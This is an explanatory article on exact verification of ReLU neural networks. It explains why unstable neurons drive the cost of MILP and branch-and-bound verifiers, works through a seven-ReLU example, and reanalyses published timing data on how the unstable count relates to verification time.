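# Unstable ReLU neurons and the cost of exact neural network verification

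## What does exact verification ask, and when is a ReLU unstable?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field that proves mathematically how computer systems behave. Testing checks a network only on chosen inputs, so passing every test doesn't prove how the network behaves on other inputs. A verifier considers a whole continuous region of inputs and tries either to prove that some property of the output holds everywhere in it or to find an input that breaks the property. Exact methods mostly target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of ReLUs is linear wherever no unit switches between these two cases. Researchers call a unit unstable if it can switch inside the region being verified. Unstable units make exact verification difficult because each one can require the verifier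 to add a binary variable or split the problem into two subproblems. The number of unstable units depends on the verifier's arithmetic as well as on the network, so it needs a careful definition before it can be used to estimate how much computation a proof needs.

### The query

A query consists of one network, one input region and one property. The standard example is the local robustness of a classifier. The region contains every image within a radius epsilon of an image x0 that the network labels correctly. Distance usually means the largest change to any single pixel (the l-infinity norm), so each pixel can change by up to epsilon independently of the others and the region is a box. The property is that the network gives every image in the region the same label as x0.

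*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, expresses this as one minimisation per wrong class, so ten classes require nine. Each minimisation finds the smallest value, over the whole region, of the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. If all these minimum margins are positive, no perturbation in the region changes the label.

The same idea applies beyond images. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem as proving that f(x) is at least 0 for every x in the region, for instance by finding the minimum of f there. Because f bends at every ReLU that switches, the problem is not convex, and a search that only moves downhill can stop at a point that is not the true minimum. In general the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case.

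### Exact and incomplete verifiers

An exact verifier, which much of the literature calls complete, always settles the query if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one leaves the query unknown because the true minimum may still be positive. Neither kind should ever certify a false property. By Li and colleagues' definition, if an exact verifier fails to prove a property, a counterexample exists.

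The gap between the two can be large. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed the smallest perturbation that changes the label of handwritten MNIST digits, on small networks with ordinary training. In the l-infinity norm, the best distance that incomplete methods could certify was less than half the exact one, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would be certified for less than 0.05. Incomplete methods do better on networks whose training suits them, but Li and colleagues note that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any fixed fraction of the true distance unless P = NP.

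In practice every run has a time limit, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that an exact verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define an instance in the field's annual competition as a network, a specification and a timeout. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Experiments on verification cost therefore usually record the time to a definite answer, with a number of queries still unsolved at the cutoff.

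Even an exact verifier can be wrong about the network as it actually runs, because most verification algorithms reason about real numbers while the network uses finite-precision arithmetic. The two can disagree when an output lies very close to the limit. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the input was legal but the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. This is a sensible compromise, though Ladner and colleagues concede that it does not settle borderline cases for every implementation.

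### Bounds on a ReLU's input

Before any search, a verifier computes limits on the number that enters each ReLU. These are the pre-activation bounds, l and u, and the verifier must be able to prove that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. They sort the ReLUs into three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and its output is z.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU is always inactive and its output is 0.
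- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, because the bounds allow both pieces.

A ReLU in either of the first two cases is stable. Definitions differ slightly at the boundary. For example, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires l to be strictly above zero for an active unit. This makes no practical difference, since a ReLU with l = 0 still outputs z over the whole region.

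Stable ReLUs take little computation to verify because they are linear. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) used this linearity to shrink networks. They deleted the always-inactive units and merged the always-active ones into a smaller set, keeping exactly the same outputs over the region. On their benchmarks, this reduced the number of ReLUs by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case.

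Whether a ReLU is stable depends on the input region, so the same unit may be stable around one image and unstable around another. Enlarging the region can increase the number of units that can actually switch between active and inactive, but never reduce it. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that was trained to be robust within a radius of 0.1. At that radius, only about 121 ReLUs per image were not proved stable, but the number rose sharply above a radius of 0.102.

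The simplest way to get l and u is interval arithmetic, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used for his basic bounds. Suppose a ReLU's input is z = b + w_1 h_1 + ... + w_n h_n, where b is a constant, the w_j are weights, and each h_j is a value from the layer before that lies between p_j and q_j. Then

l = b + the sum over j of min(w_j p_j, w_j q_j)

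u = b + the sum over j of max(w_j p_j, w_j q_j)

The lower bound pairs each positive weight with the smallest value of its h_j and each negative weight with the largest, and the upper bound does the opposite. The ReLU's output then lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), which serve as p and q for the next layer. One pass from input to output computes these bounds for the whole network and takes little more computation than running the network.

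### A network small enough to check by hand

Here is a network with seven ReLUs that shows each case. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [-1, 1]. The first layer has four ReLUs, with inputs

a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 - x2, a3 = x1 + 3, a4 = x2 - 2

and outputs h1 to h4. Write s for h1 + h2. The second layer has three ReLUs, with inputs

b1 = s - 3.5, b2 = s - 2.5, b3 = s - 1

and outputs r1 to r3. The network's output is y = h3 + h4 - r1 - r2 - r3, and the query is whether y exceeds 1.4 for every input in the region.

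Interval arithmetic puts a1 and a2 in [-2, 2], a3 in [2, 4] and a4 in [-3, -1]. So h3 equals a3, h4 is always 0, and h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 2]. Adding the intervals for h1 and h2 puts s in [0, 4], and the second-layer bounds follow by subtraction.

| ReLU input | Interval bounds | Status under these bounds | True range | True status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | [-2, 2] | unstable | [-2, 2] | unstable |
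| a2 | [-2, 2] | unstable | [-2, 2] | unstable |
| a3 | [2, 4] | always active | [2, 4] | always active |
| a4 | [-3, -1] | always inactive | [-3, -1] | always inactive |
| b1 | [-3.5, 0.5] | unstable | [-3.5, -1.5] | always inactive |
| b2 | [-2.5, 1.5] | unstable | [-2.5, -0.5] | always inactive |
| b3 | [-1, 3] | unstable | [-1, 1] | unstable |

Five of the seven ReLUs are unstable under interval arithmetic. The same arithmetic puts r1 in [0, 0.5], r2 in [0, 1.5] and r3 in [0, 3], so its lower bound on y is 2 - 0.5 - 1.5 - 3 = -3. That is far below 1.4, and an incomplete verifier with no better method would have to return "unknown".

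The property is nevertheless true. The sum s never exceeds 2, because s = 2·x1 if a1 and a2 are both positive, and if only one of them is positive, s equals that one. So r1 and r2 are always 0, and y = x1 + 3 - r3. Where s is at most 1, r3 is 0 and y = x1 + 3, which is at least 2. Where s is above 1, y = x1 + 4 - s. This equals 4 - x1 if a1 and a2 are both positive, 4 - x2 if only a1 is, and 4 + x2 if only a2 is, so it is at least 3. The true minimum is therefore 2, at x1 = -1.

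### Stable in truth, unstable to the verifier

The ReLUs at b1 and b2 can never switch on, but the interval bounds in the table don't prove this. The error starts at s, where interval arithmetic adds the maxima of h1 and h2 as if the two could vary independently. For s to reach 4, a1 and a2 would both have to equal 2 at the same input. Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1, that requires x1 = 2, which is outside the region.

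This problem does not arise in the first layer when the region is a box, because the inputs are independent. Interval arithmetic then gives the tightest possible bounds for that layer, as *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) explains. Later layers take their inputs from units that depend on the same x1 and x2, so the bounds get looser with each layer. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the bounds typically grow exponentially with depth.

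The "number of unstable ReLUs" can therefore mean two things. One is the number of truly unstable ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. The small network has three. The other is the unstable count under a given bounding method, meaning the number of ReLUs the method fails to prove stable, which is five for interval arithmetic. This count is always at least the true number, because valid bounds may fail to prove that a stable ReLU is stable but can never prove that a truly unstable one is. Tjeng and colleagues label the column in their results "possibly unstable", which is a more accurate name for this count.

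In principle, one can compute the true number of unstable ReLUs by maximising and minimising each ReLU's input exactly over the valid inputs and checking the signs. But this means solving problems of the same kind as the original query for every unit. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) describes this method as one that does not scale to large networks. Zhong and colleagues give a short argument that deciding whether a ReLU is truly stable is NP-hard. If one extra ReLU is attached to the output of a network, its input is the network's output, so deciding whether that ReLU is always active means deciding whether the output is always at least 0, which is already a verification query.

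In practice, the number of units a verifier counts as unstable depends on its bounding method. Plate and colleagues bounded the same 1,080 small networks twice, once with interval arithmetic and once by solving linear programs, which take some of the dependence between units into account. A third of the networks used ordinary ReLUs and the rest used a capped variant. On average, the share of units proved stable was 5.5 percentage points higher with the linear programs. This difference is modest, and it may be larger or smaller on other networks. Still, a count of unstable units is incomplete unless the bounding method is given, and counts obtained with different methods are not directly comparable.

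### The triangle relaxation

A verifier that leaves a ReLU unstable still has to say something about its output, and linear methods need that something to be linear. Ehlers replaced the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest convex region that contains it between l and u. For input z and output h, three inequalities describe the region:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l)

The last one is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and together the three enclose a triangle. The triangle contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce, so a lower limit that a verifier proves with triangles in place of ReLUs also holds for the real network. But the triangle also contains pairs the ReLU cannot produce. The gap is widest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the triangle allows outputs up to -ul/(u - l).

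Many current verifiers simplify the shape further to propagate bounds quickly. They keep the upper line and replace the two lower edges with a single line h ≥ αz, where the verifier can tune α between 0 and 1 (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

Loose bounds make the triangle relaxation looser, because l and u fix its upper line. In the small network, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives s = 2, true outputs r1 = 0, r2 = 0 and r3 = 1, and y = 3. With the interval bounds from the table, and with s held at its true value, the triangles allow r1 to reach 0.25, r2 to reach 0.75 and r3 to reach 1.5. Those values would lower y to 1.5. Of that 1.5 drop, 1.0 comes from b1 and b2, two ReLUs that are never active. If the verifier had proved them inactive, it would not have needed triangles for them.

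Even with good bounds, triangle relaxations alone often fail to settle a query. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) stress in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that it does not give the tightest relaxation of a whole network. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately, on networks with both normal and robust training. The radii they could certify were only slightly larger than those from a method that needs less computation, and the smallest perturbations an attack could find were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Some of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss the nearest counterexample. To close the gap, whatever its cause, an exact verifier must return to the unstable ReLUs and handle their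 two linear pieces separately instead of relaxing them into a triangle.

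## Why does an unstable ReLU cost a binary variable or a branch?

An unstable ReLU has two linear pieces, r = 0 and r = z, where z is its input and r its output. No single linear equation covers both, so a verifier that relies on linear methods must record which piece applies. It can add a variable that must be 0 or 1, or it can make two copies of the problem, one for each piece. These approaches are similar, because solvers usually handle 0-or-1 variables by making copies of the problem in which those variables have fixed values.

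### The choice as a binary variable

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable a and four inequalities:

r ≤ z - l(1 - a), r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≥ 0, with a equal to 0 or 1

Suppose a = 0. Then r ≤ ua becomes r ≤ 0, which combined with r ≥ 0 gives r = 0. The constraint r ≥ z now requires z ≤ 0, so the solver can choose a = 0 only where the ReLU is inactive. The remaining constraint becomes 0 ≤ z - l, which already holds because l is a lower bound on z.

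Suppose instead that a = 1. Then r ≤ z - l(1 - a) becomes r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z forces r = z. The constraint r ≥ 0 now requires z ≥ 0, and r ≤ u adds nothing. At z = 0, either value of a is allowed, and both give an output of 0. So the five conditions describe the ReLU exactly.

A MILP solver usually starts by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting a take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. For a given z, the output r can then be as large as the smaller of ua and z - l(1 - a). Raising a increases ua and decreases z - l(1 - a), because l is negative. The best value for r is therefore where the two are equal, at a = (z - l)/(u - l), and there

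r = u(z - l)/(u - l)

This is the upper edge of the triangle from the previous section, and r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z are its two lower edges, so the relaxed MILP is the triangle relaxation. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) describe this equivalence as folklore and prove it in full in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 removes the points of the triangle that aren't on the ReLU's graph.

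A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because one linear equation describes it over the whole region. The small network from the previous section has seven ReLUs and needs five binary variables with interval bounds, but would need three with exact bounds.

The bounds also matter for ReLUs that stay unstable, because l and u are coefficients in the constraints. Several earlier verifiers replaced l with -M and u with M, where M is the larger of -l and u. The encoding is still exact when a is 0 or 1, but its relaxation is looser. For b1 in the small network, with l = -3.5 and u = 0.5, the maximum r at z = 0 is 0.4375 with the triangle and 1.75 with M = 3.5.

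Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on the robustly trained MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Switching to M raised the mean time per image from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds and the mean number of search-tree nodes from 1.91 to 1,279. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, presumably because the linear programs for later layers include the loose relaxations of earlier ones. So two verifiers can use the same binary variables for a network and still need very different amounts of computation.

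### The choice as a split

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure that checks numerical constraints. A simple way to use one is to describe each ReLU as an either-or condition and let the solver try the combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that n ReLUs can produce 2^n subproblems this way, and that this happens in practice, which limits the method to very small networks.

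Reluplex, the program by Katz and colleagues, delays deciding whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that moves from one candidate solution to another. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input z and one for its output r, and their values may temporarily violate r = max(z, 0). Reluplex then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only when necessary, by assuming that the unit is active or inactive and backtracking if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and report that many of the ReLUs never needed a split.

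Ehlers's verifier, Planet, explicitly assigns phases to ReLUs, either active or inactive. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver picks phases for some of the ReLUs. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether any input is consistent with the choices so far, using triangle relaxations for the ReLUs still undecided. If no input is consistent, no extension of those choices is possible either, so Planet discards all the extensions at once.

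Planet also looks for a smaller set of phases that explains the contradiction. It allows the phase constraints to be violated, minimises the total violation, and drops the constraints that need no violation because they had no part in the conflict. The SAT solver then stores the reduced combination as a rule and never tries it again. Such rules can also be reused in later queries. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, point out that a combination of phases that is impossible in one input region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. They kept these rules across related queries in the verifier Marabou and achieved speedups of up to 1.9 times.

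Reluplex and Planet came out of logic-based solving, but *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes both as forms of branch-and-bound. The verifier starts at the root, the original query, and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound doesn't settle the query, the verifier splits the query into two subproblems, or nodes, and repeats the process on each. It can drop a node once the node's bound proves the property or no input satisfies the node's constraints. The search ends early if the verifier finds a counterexample.

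Sometimes no split is needed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) works through a toy query on which the bound from Planet's first linear program is enough to settle the query, so Planet finishes without calling its SAT solver.

Verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs) split ReLUs in the same way. For example, α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner of the verification competition, which includes the methods of Zhou and colleagues, creates one subproblem with the constraint z ≥ 0, where r = z, and another with z ≤ 0, where r = 0. At each node it passes linear bounds through the layers instead of solving a full linear program, which is looser but fast enough to process many nodes in parallel.

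Splitting makes the answer exact because fixing a ReLU's phase removes its triangle relaxation and the error that comes with it. Once a verifier has fixed the phase of every unstable ReLU, each unit in the network follows a linear equation, with a linear inequality to keep its input on the correct side of zero. If the input region and the property are also linear, finding the lowest output is an ordinary linear program. In practice, the aim is to finish long before every phase is fixed.

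### The small network in seven nodes

The query on the small network was whether y exceeds 1.4 for every x1 and x2 in [-1, 1]. Under interval bounds, the ReLUs at a1, a2, b1, b2 and b3 are unstable, so there are 2^5 = 32 conceivable combinations of phases. The search below keeps the interval bounds at every node and solves the linear program with triangles for whichever ReLUs it hasn't split. (A verifier can also recompute the bounds after a split, which may settle other ReLUs too.)

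The root bound takes three lines of arithmetic. The upper edges of the triangles for a1 and a2 are

h1 ≤ (a1 + 2)/2, h2 ≤ (a2 + 2)/2

Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1, adding these gives s ≤ x1 + 2. The upper edges for b1, b2 and b3 are

r1 ≤ 0.125s, r2 ≤ 0.375s, r3 ≤ 0.75s

So y = x1 + 3 - r1 - r2 - r3 is at least x1 + 3 - 1.25(x1 + 2), which equals 0.5 - 0.25·x1. This lower bound is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals 0.25. That is much better than the -3 from interval arithmetic alone, but not enough to prove that y exceeds 1.4.

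The verifier now splits b3, then b2, then b1. This order happens to work well, but how to choose an order is a separate problem.

| Node | Phases fixed so far | Lower bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.25 | split b3 |
| 2 | b3 inactive | 1.5 | proved |
| 3 | b3 active | 0.5 | split b2 |
| 4 | b3 active, b2 inactive | 1.6875 | proved |
| 5 | b3 active, b2 active | 1.125 | split b1 |
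| 6 | b3 active, b2 active, b1 inactive | 1.5 | proved |
| 7 | b3 active, b2 active, b1 active | none | impossible |

Node 2 shows how a split helps. With b3 inactive, r3 is exactly 0 and s can't exceed 1. The remaining triangles limit r1 + r2 to 0.5s, which is at most 0.5, so y is at least x1 + 3 - 0.5 = x1 + 2.5, which is never less than 1.5. In node 3, r3 is exactly s - 1, but s can still reach 3 in the relaxation. At x1 = 1 and s = 3, the triangles for b1 and b2 allow r1 + r2 = 1.5, which gives y = 4 - 2 - 1.5 = 0.5.

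Node 7 contains no inputs, because an active b1 needs s ≥ 3.5 and the triangles at a1 and a2 limit s to 3. This contradiction does not depend on the active phases of b2 and b3, so a verifier that analyses its conflicts, as Planet does, could record that b1 is never active and apply this rule anywhere in the tree.

The search visits 7 nodes, 4 of them leaves, whereas a full tree over five ReLUs would have 63 nodes and 32 leaves. The ReLUs at a1 and a2 switch within the region, but the verifier did not have to split them because their triangle relaxations were tight enough for this property. Two of the three splits were on b2 and b1, which never switch on. Even in a network this small, the unstable ReLUs that require a branch are not the same as the ones that switch.

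### From 2^U patterns to exponential time

The usual explanation for why unstable ReLUs make exact verification slow starts with the number of unstable ReLUs, U. Each has two phases, so there are at most 2^U combinations, known as activation patterns. Each additional unstable ReLU doubles this limit, so 20 allow up to about a million patterns and 40 allow up to about a trillion.

In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues conclude from the limit on the number of patterns that, for any exact verifier that distinguishes the phases, the worst-case number of subproblems and running time both grow at least as fast as 2^U. They add that each ReLU made stable halves this worst-case search.

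The number of patterns gives only an upper limit on the size of the tree, so the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the verifier splits each unstable ReLU at most once along any path, the tree is at most U levels deep and has at most 2^U leaves. Pruning determines how much of that tree the verifier visits. Showing that the search must be at least that large would require a family of queries on which no verifier of this kind can prune, which the count doesn't provide.

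Making ten more ReLUs stable divides the cap by 1,024, but the actual tree may not shrink at all if the verifier would not have split those ten anyway. It could also shrink by more than a factor of 1,024 if the better bounds tighten the relaxation elsewhere.

Many of the 2^U patterns may not occur for any input in the region. In the small network, only 7 of the 32 do (the match with the 7 nodes is a coincidence). The difference can be enormous when a network has few inputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, computed the exact maximum of networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs. These ReLUs allow up to about 4.3 billion patterns. But each ReLU switches along a plane in the input space, and the network is linear between these planes, so its maximum over a box lies at a point where three planes or faces of the box meet.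 With 32 planes and 6 faces, there are only 8,436 sets of three to check.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives exact algorithms for deciding whether deeper ReLU networks can give a positive output. They run in time N^((ℓ-1)d + O(1)), where N is the size of the problem in bits, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. If ℓ and d are fixed, this is polynomial in N however many of the ReLUs are unstable, so exact verification doesn't always take at least 2^U steps. The algorithms are little practical help for images, though, because an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which would make the exponent at least 784 for a network with two or more layers.

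Exact verification is still hard in general, and Soltanalian's main result shows one way this happens by converting a logical formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, and the network has a single hidden layer with four ReLUs per clause. Each clause that an assignment of the variables satisfies adds 1/3 to the output, and the other clauses add nothing. The output can therefore reach m/3 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast exact verifier could quickly decide whether such an assignment exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

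Such constructions can remain hard without perfectly aligned weights. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight at a fixed level of 2^-11 and proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on all the resulting networks, under the standard assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. The proof uses formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or leave at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied. The gap in output between the two kinds grows with m, and with high probability it stays larger than the effect of the noise. The theorem doesn't show whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

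Even this hard family doesn't need 2^U steps. Before the noise, all 4m ReLUs are unstable, so there are at most 2^(4m) activation patterns. But the maximum always lies at a corner of the input box, and the formula has at most 3m variables, so checking 2^(3m) corners is enough. This is still exponential, but in the number of variables in the formula, which is smaller than the number of unstable ReLUs.

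On real queries, the actual search can be far smaller than the limit. The MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues used for their test of M had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, enough for more than 10^36 patterns. With their full method, the solver explored 1.91 nodes per image on average and reported zero nodes for at least half of the images. Verifiers with the same limit can also differ widely in speed. Tjeng and colleagues found their method 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at computing the smallest perturbation that changes a digit's label, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper.

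Other queries do run into exponential growth. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. It verified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds per image and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Up to 90% could have been robust, so half of the images were still undecided. They explain that the number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to time, while the number it needs to process grows exponentially with the depth at which it can prune. If no pruning happens, 200 times as much time adds fewer than eight levels to the tree. For queries like these, the cost does grow exponentially, as 2^U suggests, but the exponent is the number of splits the verifier needs before its bounds are good enough, which can be far below U.

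### What deleting stable ReLUs saves

Stable ReLUs need no splits, so a verifier can remove them before the search starts. Zhong and colleagues do this with a method called network reduction, which shrank networks by a factor of 10.6 on average.

Always-inactive ReLUs can simply be deleted, but always-active ones can't, because their outputs affect the next layer. Suppose k always-active ReLUs feed into a layer with n units. Each unit receives a weighted sum of the k outputs, and since an always-active ReLU passes on its input unchanged, that sum is a linear function of the outputs of the layer before the ReLUs. The method replaces the k ReLUs with n new ones, each computing one of these sums. It adds a constant to keep each new ReLU active and subtracts the same constant in the next layer. This removes many ReLUs when k is much larger than n, so the method works backwards from the output,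 where a classifier might have only ten units.

Zhong and colleagues compared three verifiers on the original and reduced versions of image classifiers. They used 12 networks and 359 robustness queries, having removed queries already known to be false. α,β-CROWN and VeriNet are exact verifiers, and PRIMA is incomplete. VeriNet ran on only eight of the networks because of a licence limit. The speedups are averages over networks, mostly on queries that finished in both versions.

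| Verifier | Time limit per query | Average speedup | Proved on original networks | Proved on reduced networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 300 s | 1.52 | 335 | 346 |
| VeriNet | 300 s | 1.65 | 81 | 102 |
| PRIMA | 2,000 s | 1.99 | 61 | 98 |

α,β-CROWN's timeouts fell from 24 to 13. VeriNet's gain of 21 proofs looks larger than it is because 18 of them came from two networks that it couldn't process in their original form. The reduction took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds on average, depending on the network.

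These speedups are useful but small compared with the number of ReLUs removed. On the largest network, the average number of ReLUs fell from 286,820 to about 7,207, a factor of 40, and α,β-CROWN became 2.5 times faster. On a fully connected network where the number fell only from 1,536 to 992, the speedup was a factor of 1.12.

The difference makes sense because deleting a stable ReLU makes each node faster to process but leaves U and the limit on the size of the tree unchanged, since the verifier would never have split that ReLU. The tree can still change a little, because reduction alters the weights that α,β-CROWN and VeriNet use to choose their next split. The time saved per node depends on the bounding method. PRIMA, which had the largest average speedup, uses a method whose running time grows with the cube of the layer width, while the running time of α,β-CROWN's method depends much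 less on the number of intermediate units.

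## Across different networks, does the unstable count track verification time?

A verifier never branches on stable ReLUs, so the number of unstable ReLUs should predict a network's verification time better than the total number of ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues reported this pattern in 2017 (published in 2019), and their data loosely support it. Networks with more unstable ReLUs usually took longer to verify, but two of the eleven test settings were far from the trend. Later results from a GPU-based verifier show a similar pattern with similar exceptions.

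### Two networks with the same architecture

The simplest comparison is between two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs. Both were trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and Tjeng and colleagues verified both at that radius. The first network was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, derived from a linear program. The second was trained on adversarial examples, inputs that an attack has altered to cause mistakes.

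The first network, the one from the test of M in the MILP encoding, had 121 unstable ReLUs per image and a mean verification time of 3.52 seconds. The second had 546 and a mean time of 135.74 seconds, 39 times as long. Both networks have the same total number of ReLUs, so the total can't explain the difference.

The two networks also differ in how many wrong labels the verifier rules out before the search. It can drop a label if the upper bound on that label's score is below the lower bound on some other label's score. Each remaining wrong label usually needs its own binary variable, because the problem has to encode which of them scores highest. The verifier eliminated 6.57 labels per image on the first network and only 3.14 on the second. So the pair shows that architecture alone doesn't determine verification time, but not how much of the gap comes from the unstable ReLUs.

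The times also depend on 2017 software and hardware. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi 7.5.2, a commercial MILP solver, on a virtual machine with eight 2.2 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory. They stopped a query if the search took more than 1,200 seconds. They counted a ReLU as unstable if neither interval arithmetic nor linear programming could prove it stable. When they ran the first network with two free solvers instead, the mean time rose from 3.52 seconds to 18.92 with Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK. You therefore can't convert an unstable count into seconds without knowing the solver, so it is more useful to check whether the count ranks networks correctly by verification time.

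### Eleven settings in order

The full data cover eleven settings, each combining a network and a radius. The figures below are averages per image, ordered by unstable count. Networks labelled "LP" or "SDP" were trained to minimise an upper bound on the loss, obtained from a linear program or a semidefinite program (a more general kind of convex problem). Those labelled "adversarial" were trained on adversarial examples. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

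| Network and training | Data, radius | Unstable ReLUs | Total ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Mean time (s) | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 55 | 400 | 4.77 | 3.69 | 87.17 |
| Small convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.2 | 116 | 4,804 | 5.84 | 7.32 | 15.71 |
| Small convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 121 | 4,804 | 6.57 | 3.52 | 1.91 |
| Small convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.3 | 151 | 4,804 | 4.57 | 5.13 | 31.58 |
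| Small convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.4 | 173 | 4,804 | 2.67 | 5.07 | 57.32 |
| One hidden layer, SDP | MNIST, 0.1 | 298 | 500 | 0.00 | 312.43 | 4,641.33 |
| Large convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 312 | 48,064 | 6.87 | 46.33 | 8.18 |
| Small convolutional, LP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 371 | 6,244 | 7.06 | 22.41 | 195.67 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | MNIST, 0.1 | 546 | 4,804 | 3.14 | 135.74 | 749.55 |
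| Large convolutional, LP | MNIST, 0.3 | 576 | 48,064 | 5.43 | 98.79 | 305.82 |
| ResNet, LP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,906 | 107,496 | 6.94 | 15.23 | 41.38 |

Tjeng and colleagues describe the relationship in words and give no coefficients, but anyone can calculate them from these rows. A rank correlation compares the order of the settings on two measures. It is 1 if the orders match, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's version gives:

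| Measure | Correlation with mean time | Correlation with mean nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Total ReLUs | 0.25 | -0.22 |
| Labels eliminated | -0.15 | -0.48 |

The unstable count has the strongest relationship with time. If the rankings by unstable count and by time were unrelated, chance would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero as 0.67 about 2 or 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the settings as independent, and they overlap a lot. Eight of the eleven networks had LP training, and five are the same small convolutional network trained on MNIST in different ways. Eleven points with this much overlap can support little more than a rough ordering.

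The evidence that verification time falls as more labels are eliminated is weaker than Tjeng and colleagues suggest in their main text. Across the five networks they use there to illustrate the relationship, the rank correlation between eliminated labels and time is -0.7, slightly stronger than the 0.6 between unstable ReLUs and time. When the six other settings from the appendix are included, the correlation for labels weakens to -0.15. Across all eleven settings, time is much more strongly correlated with the unstable count than with the number of eliminated labels.

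The correlation between the unstable count and the number of nodes tests more directly whether unstable ReLUs make the search larger. It is 0.41, noticeably weaker than the correlation with time, and chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about a fifth of the time. The network with the fewest unstable ReLUs, 55, needed more nodes on average than six of the others. The number of labels eliminated correlates slightly more strongly with nodes, at -0.48, but with so few networks the difference in strength means little.

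The value for total ReLUs changes sign between the two columns. This makes sense if larger networks take longer to bound and longer per search node but don't need a larger search. It also fits the modest speedups that Zhong and colleagues got from deleting stable ReLUs.

### Two settings far from the trend

The ResNet has more than three times as many unstable ReLUs as any other network in the table, yet it is only sixth slowest. It averages only 41 nodes, even though 1,906 units might need a split. One likely reason is that the bounds already eliminated 6.94 of the nine wrong labels on average, leaving about two to rule out. Another is that the ResNet has eleven layers of ReLUs, and bounds get looser with depth, so some of the 1,906 may never switch.

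The network also misclassifies 72.93% of test images. An image that the network already gets wrong is its own counterexample, so the verifier doesn't need to search for one. If the mean includes these images and they took almost no time, the mean for correctly classified images could be as high as 56 seconds. The ResNet would then rank higher in verification time, but it would still be faster to verify than three networks with far fewer unstable ReLUs.

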